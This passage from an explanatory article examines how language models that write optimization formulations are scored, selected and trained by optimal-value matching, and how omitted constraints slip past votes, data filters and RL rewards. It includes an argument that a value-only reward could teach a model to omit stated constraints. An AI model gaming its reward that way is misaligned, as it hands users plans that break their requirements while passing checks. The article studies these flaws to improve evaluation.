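| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
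| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Threshold rule | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Li and Hai's tests | 47.7% | 0.0% |

The last zero was guaranteed, because Li and Hai drew the 60 correct formulations from those that had passed their tests.

The majority vote seems to work well on omissions. It missed 3 of the 108 mutants that remained after excluding 24 with only a doubled objective or a redundant extra constraint, so it must have flagged at least 9 of the 12 with a missing constraint. It found 43 mutants that Li and Hai's tests missed, and missed only one that the tests found. But a failed test provides proof by identifying the number and the response that can't be right, whereas a reviewer's verdict is an opinion that someone has to check. The vote also flagged 18 of the 24 excluded mutants, although their changes didn't affect the best plan.

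Li and Hai also had DeepSeek-V4-flash review 5,769 candidates that Qwen2.5-7B had written for four benchmarks. It flagged 96.5% of those with the wrong optimal value and 35.6% (about 700) of those with the right one. Li and Hai treat these 700 as false accusations, and many probably are, since this reviewer often requires whole numbers where the annotations allow fractions. But an incorrect formulation can still have the right optimal value, so some of the 700 may be faulty candidates that optimal-value matching accepts. People would have to read them against the problem texts to find out how many.

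## When optimal-value matching is used to select or train language models

Developers also compare optimal values before the final scoring, to choose among a language model's answers, to select examples to train it on, and to reward it during training. A candidate that omits a slack constraint can pass the comparison at each stage, and a final score based on the same comparison won't detect the omission.

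### Voting on the optimal value

A language model can write several different candidate formulations for one problem because its output varies between attempts. In majority voting, a program solves all the candidates and accepts the most common optimal value. The method needs no reference value, so a firm can use it on its own problems. It works well when correct candidates return the same value and faulty ones return many different values.

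Candidate formulations that omit a slack constraint return the same optimal value as correct ones. Suppose a language model writes eight candidates for the workshop problem, of which three are correct, three omit the sales limit and two reverse it. At the original profits, the correct candidates and those that omit the limit return $5,000, while the two that reverse it return $3,600. A majority vote on the optimal value gives the right answer, but half of the candidates that returned it lack the sales limit, and a firm that wants to reuse the formulation could pick one of those.

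If a bookshelf earns $60, the three correct candidates return $5,700 and the other five return $6,000, so the wrong value wins. Writing more candidates doesn't solve this. If each candidate has a 60% chance of returning $6,000 and a 40% chance of $5,700, the correct value gets an outright majority about 17% of the time with eight candidates and about 2% with 101.

Li and Hai tested majority voting on eight candidates that Qwen2.5-7B generated for each problem. The last column of the table shows the score if the reference value were used to pick a matching candidate whenever there was one.

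| Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote of eight | Matching candidate always picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 35.1% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| MAMO, easier part | 37.7% | 43.6% | 56.7% |
| MAMO, harder part | 11.7% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| IndustryOR | 5.7% | 6.8% | 9.1% |

On NL4OPT, the gap between 39.3% and 50.6% is 27 of the 239 problems. In each of these, at least one candidate had the right value, but a candidate with a different value won the vote. In all these figures, a candidate counts as correct if its optimal value matches, so even the 50.6% may include formulations with missing constraints.

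When DeepSeek-V4-flash judged the candidates by reading them, its selections scored 43.9% on NL4OPT. As with ReLoop's repairs, choosing a complete formulation over one that omits a slack constraint does not raise the score.

*Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) adds features of the formulation to the vote. A language model answers each problem in ten expert roles, and the method compares these candidates on four features: the optimal value, the direction of optimisation, the number of yes-or-no variables and the number of other whole-number variables. For each feature, a candidate scores the square root of the number of candidates that share its result, counting itself. The candidate with the highest total supplies the answer.

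This can expose a missing whole-number requirement. In the metal problem, suppose seven candidates require whole numbers and three allow fractions. All ten return 2,250, but the seven each score 3√10 + √7, or about 12.1, and the three each score 3√10 + √3, or about 11.2. On the original workshop data, leaving out the sales limit changes none of the four features, so it would not affect a candidate's score.

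With five answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, the added features raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 42.2% to 45.0%. Chen and colleagues also scored these answers by optimal value. Adding the number of constraints as a fifth feature might expose some omissions. However, correct formulations can contain different numbers of constraints, and the vote would still fail if most candidates omitted the same constraint.

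### Training examples kept because two values agree

Training a language model for this task requires many problems with worked formulations. These are scarce and expensive to annotate, as Xiao and colleagues note, so developers generate them with language models. In *OptMATH*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2025) start with formulations for more than 50 classes of problem. A program fills in the numbers and a language model describes the resulting instance in words. Another language model then writes a new formulation from the description. Lu and colleagues solve both formulations and keep the example only if the optimal values agree.

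The example they keep consists of the description and the new formulation, so some omissions do no harm. If the description leaves out the workshop's sales limit, the new formulation will probably leave it out too. The two then form a correct example of a workshop that can sell any number of bookshelves.

An example is harmful when its description includes the limit but its new formulation omits it. At the original profits, both formulations return $5,000, so the filter keeps the example, which trains the language model to ignore a stated requirement. Lu and colleagues also use the accepted examples to train the language model that writes the new formulations, so that model could be trained on its own omissions.

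Manual analysis reportedly found the descriptions, formulations and data equivalent in 99.6% of cases, which would leave about one faulty example in 250.

Chen and colleagues store only the problem text and the optimal value that won their vote, so an omitted constraint that doesn't change the value leaves their training data correct. If candidates with a missing constraint win the vote with a wrong value, that value becomes the training label and correct formulations won't match it.

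### Rewards for the right value

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to training problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chen and colleagues add up these rewards:

| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| The answer has the required format | 0.5 |
| The code runs | 1 |
| The optimal value is within 0.01 of the stored one | 2 |
| The formulation uses an advanced technique and has the right value (second stage of training only) | 1 |

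At the original profits, a workshop candidate that omits the sales limit receives 3.5 points in the first stage, the same as a correct one, because no part of the reward depends on whether the limit is present.

The second-stage bonus does depend on the formulation's structure. It goes to formulations with yes-or-no variables, nonlinear terms or "Big-M" constraints, which use a large constant to switch a rule on or off. But a formulation can earn it without including the required constraints. A workshop candidate with an unnecessary yes-or-no variable and no sales limit could earn 4.5 points, one more than a correct linear program.

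Chen and colleagues print an NL4OPT problem that shows how an unusable plan could earn full marks. A company must deliver at least 200 tyres in as few trips as possible. A plane carries 10 tyres per trip for $1,000 and a truck carries 6 for $700. Plane trips can't outnumber truck trips, and the budget is $22,000. The fewest possible trips is 26, for example 12 by plane and 14 by truck, which costs $21,800. If a candidate omits the budget constraint, the minimum is still 26, so it would earn the full reward, but the solver may return 13 trips of each kind, which costs $22,100 and exceeds the budget.

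A value-only reward could even favour omitting a constraint. Suppose a language model reverses the sales limit in one in ten attempts to write it. At the original profits, each reversal loses the 2 points for the right value. Attempting the constraint therefore earns 3.3 points on average, while omitting it always earns 3.5. Omitting it loses 2 points on problems where the limit changes the optimal value. If fewer than one in ten training problems are like that, and the language model can't distinguish them from the others, it earns more by always omitting the limit.

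This follows from the reward's definition, but nobody seems to have shown that it happens in practice. Most omissions probably lose points on small problems, since 58% of Li and Hai's omission mutants had a different optimal value. The risk is greater for limits that rarely bind, such as those on emergency storage.

Solver-based rewards remain in use. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) trains language models on them for three different solvers.

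*OR-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on test problems without stored answers, and part of the reward goes to candidates that agree with the majority vote. In the workshop example with a bookshelf profit of $60, the five candidates that return $6,000 would earn this reward and the three correct ones would not, so training would make the faulty answers more common.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where a language model's most common answer is wrong from cases where a small sample produces a misleading vote. It shows that systematic errors in the labels can persist as the amount of data grows.

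*StarOR* (2026) also rewards agreement on the optimal value, but adds rewards for robustness on test cases and for structural consistency.

### Testing constraints with prepared plans

In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) include the constraints themselves in the reward used to train VRPCoder, a language model that writes programs for vehicle routing problems. In these problems, vehicles from a depot must serve a set of customers, and the constraints may cover vehicle capacity, delivery times or the order of visits.

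Each training problem comes with a plan that obeys every rule and others that each break one rule. The test of a generated program keeps its constraints but replaces its objective with a constant. It then fixes the customer routes to those in one of the plans and uses the solver to check whether a feasible solution remains. If the program is correct, a feasible solution remains for the valid plan but not for the others.

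In the workshop example, a plan of 80 bookshelves and no desks would test the sales limit. It works like a witness in the containment check, but the evaluator prepares it before seeing the candidate.

One of the faulty routing plans sends a vehicle around a loop of customers that never passes through the depot. Another overloads a vehicle. In an example from Luo and colleagues, moving one customer changes the loads of two vehicles from 14.5 and 16.1 to 18.0 and 12.6. Vehicles with a capacity of 20 could carry the new loads, so they set the capacity to 17.48, which allows the original loads but not the load of 18.0. Each faulty plan breaks only one rule because a program could reject a plan that breaks two by enforcing just one of them.

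The method requires a fixed format for the route variables so the evaluator can find them in the generated program. Experts also have to write a reference formulation for each type of routing problem and define ways to break its rules. A missing rule can go unnoticed if no prepared plan tests it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their plans don't directly test every rule about the depot.

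Luo and colleagues also used these plans to audit training data filtered by optimal value. They generated training examples with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and 7,347 of the resulting programs matched the reference value. Of these, 550 (7.5%) failed the test with prepared plans. They classify 450 of the failures as omitted constraints and 100 as constraints that are too strict. The largest group of omissions, 268 programs, allowed plans that skipped a customer or contained a loop that didn't include the depot.

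Some of the 550 may be correct, because the test also fails programs whose variables it can't match or whose solver runs don't finish. Still, the rate is far above the 0.4% implied by the manual analysis of OptMATH. The two figures come from different kinds of problems and different checks, so a low error rate in one dataset is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

### What the reward changed

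VRPCoder's reward is at most 1. A program earns 0.2 if it builds a valid instance, 0.5 if its optimal value is right, and up to 0.3 for the share of prepared plans it classifies correctly. If one prepared plan is valid and three are faulty, a program that omits a slack constraint and so accepts one faulty plan earns 0.925.

The loss of 0.075 matters more than its size suggests, because training compares each program with others for the same problem and divides the difference by their spread. Suppose four of eight programs are correct and the other four omit the same slack constraint. If the reward depends only on whether the program builds and its value matches, all eight get the same reward and the comparison has no effect on training. With the prepared plans, the correct programs are one standard deviation above the average and the others one below. The gap would be the same if the omission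 had changed the optimal value.

Luo and colleagues trained another version of VRPCoder without using the prepared plans, and tested both on 700 routing problems.

| Stage | With prepared plans | Without prepared plans |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 89.0% |

The version without prepared plans was trained on more examples, including the 550 rejected programs, but solved 20 fewer problems after the first stage. The gap was 28 problems after reinforcement learning, so most of the difference was present before the reward changed.

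This is some evidence that faulty examples reduce accuracy, but Luo and colleagues scored both versions by optimal value, so the result doesn't show whether VRPCoder omits fewer slack constraints. They leave evaluating the final programs' constraints across the whole benchmark to future work, and no study appears to have measured how false acceptances during training affect a language model's later omissions. Much of the material for such a test already exists, because 376 of the 700 test problems came from the same process that generates the prepared plans. Running those plans on the programs from both versions would show whether the version trained without the faulty examples omits fewer constraints.
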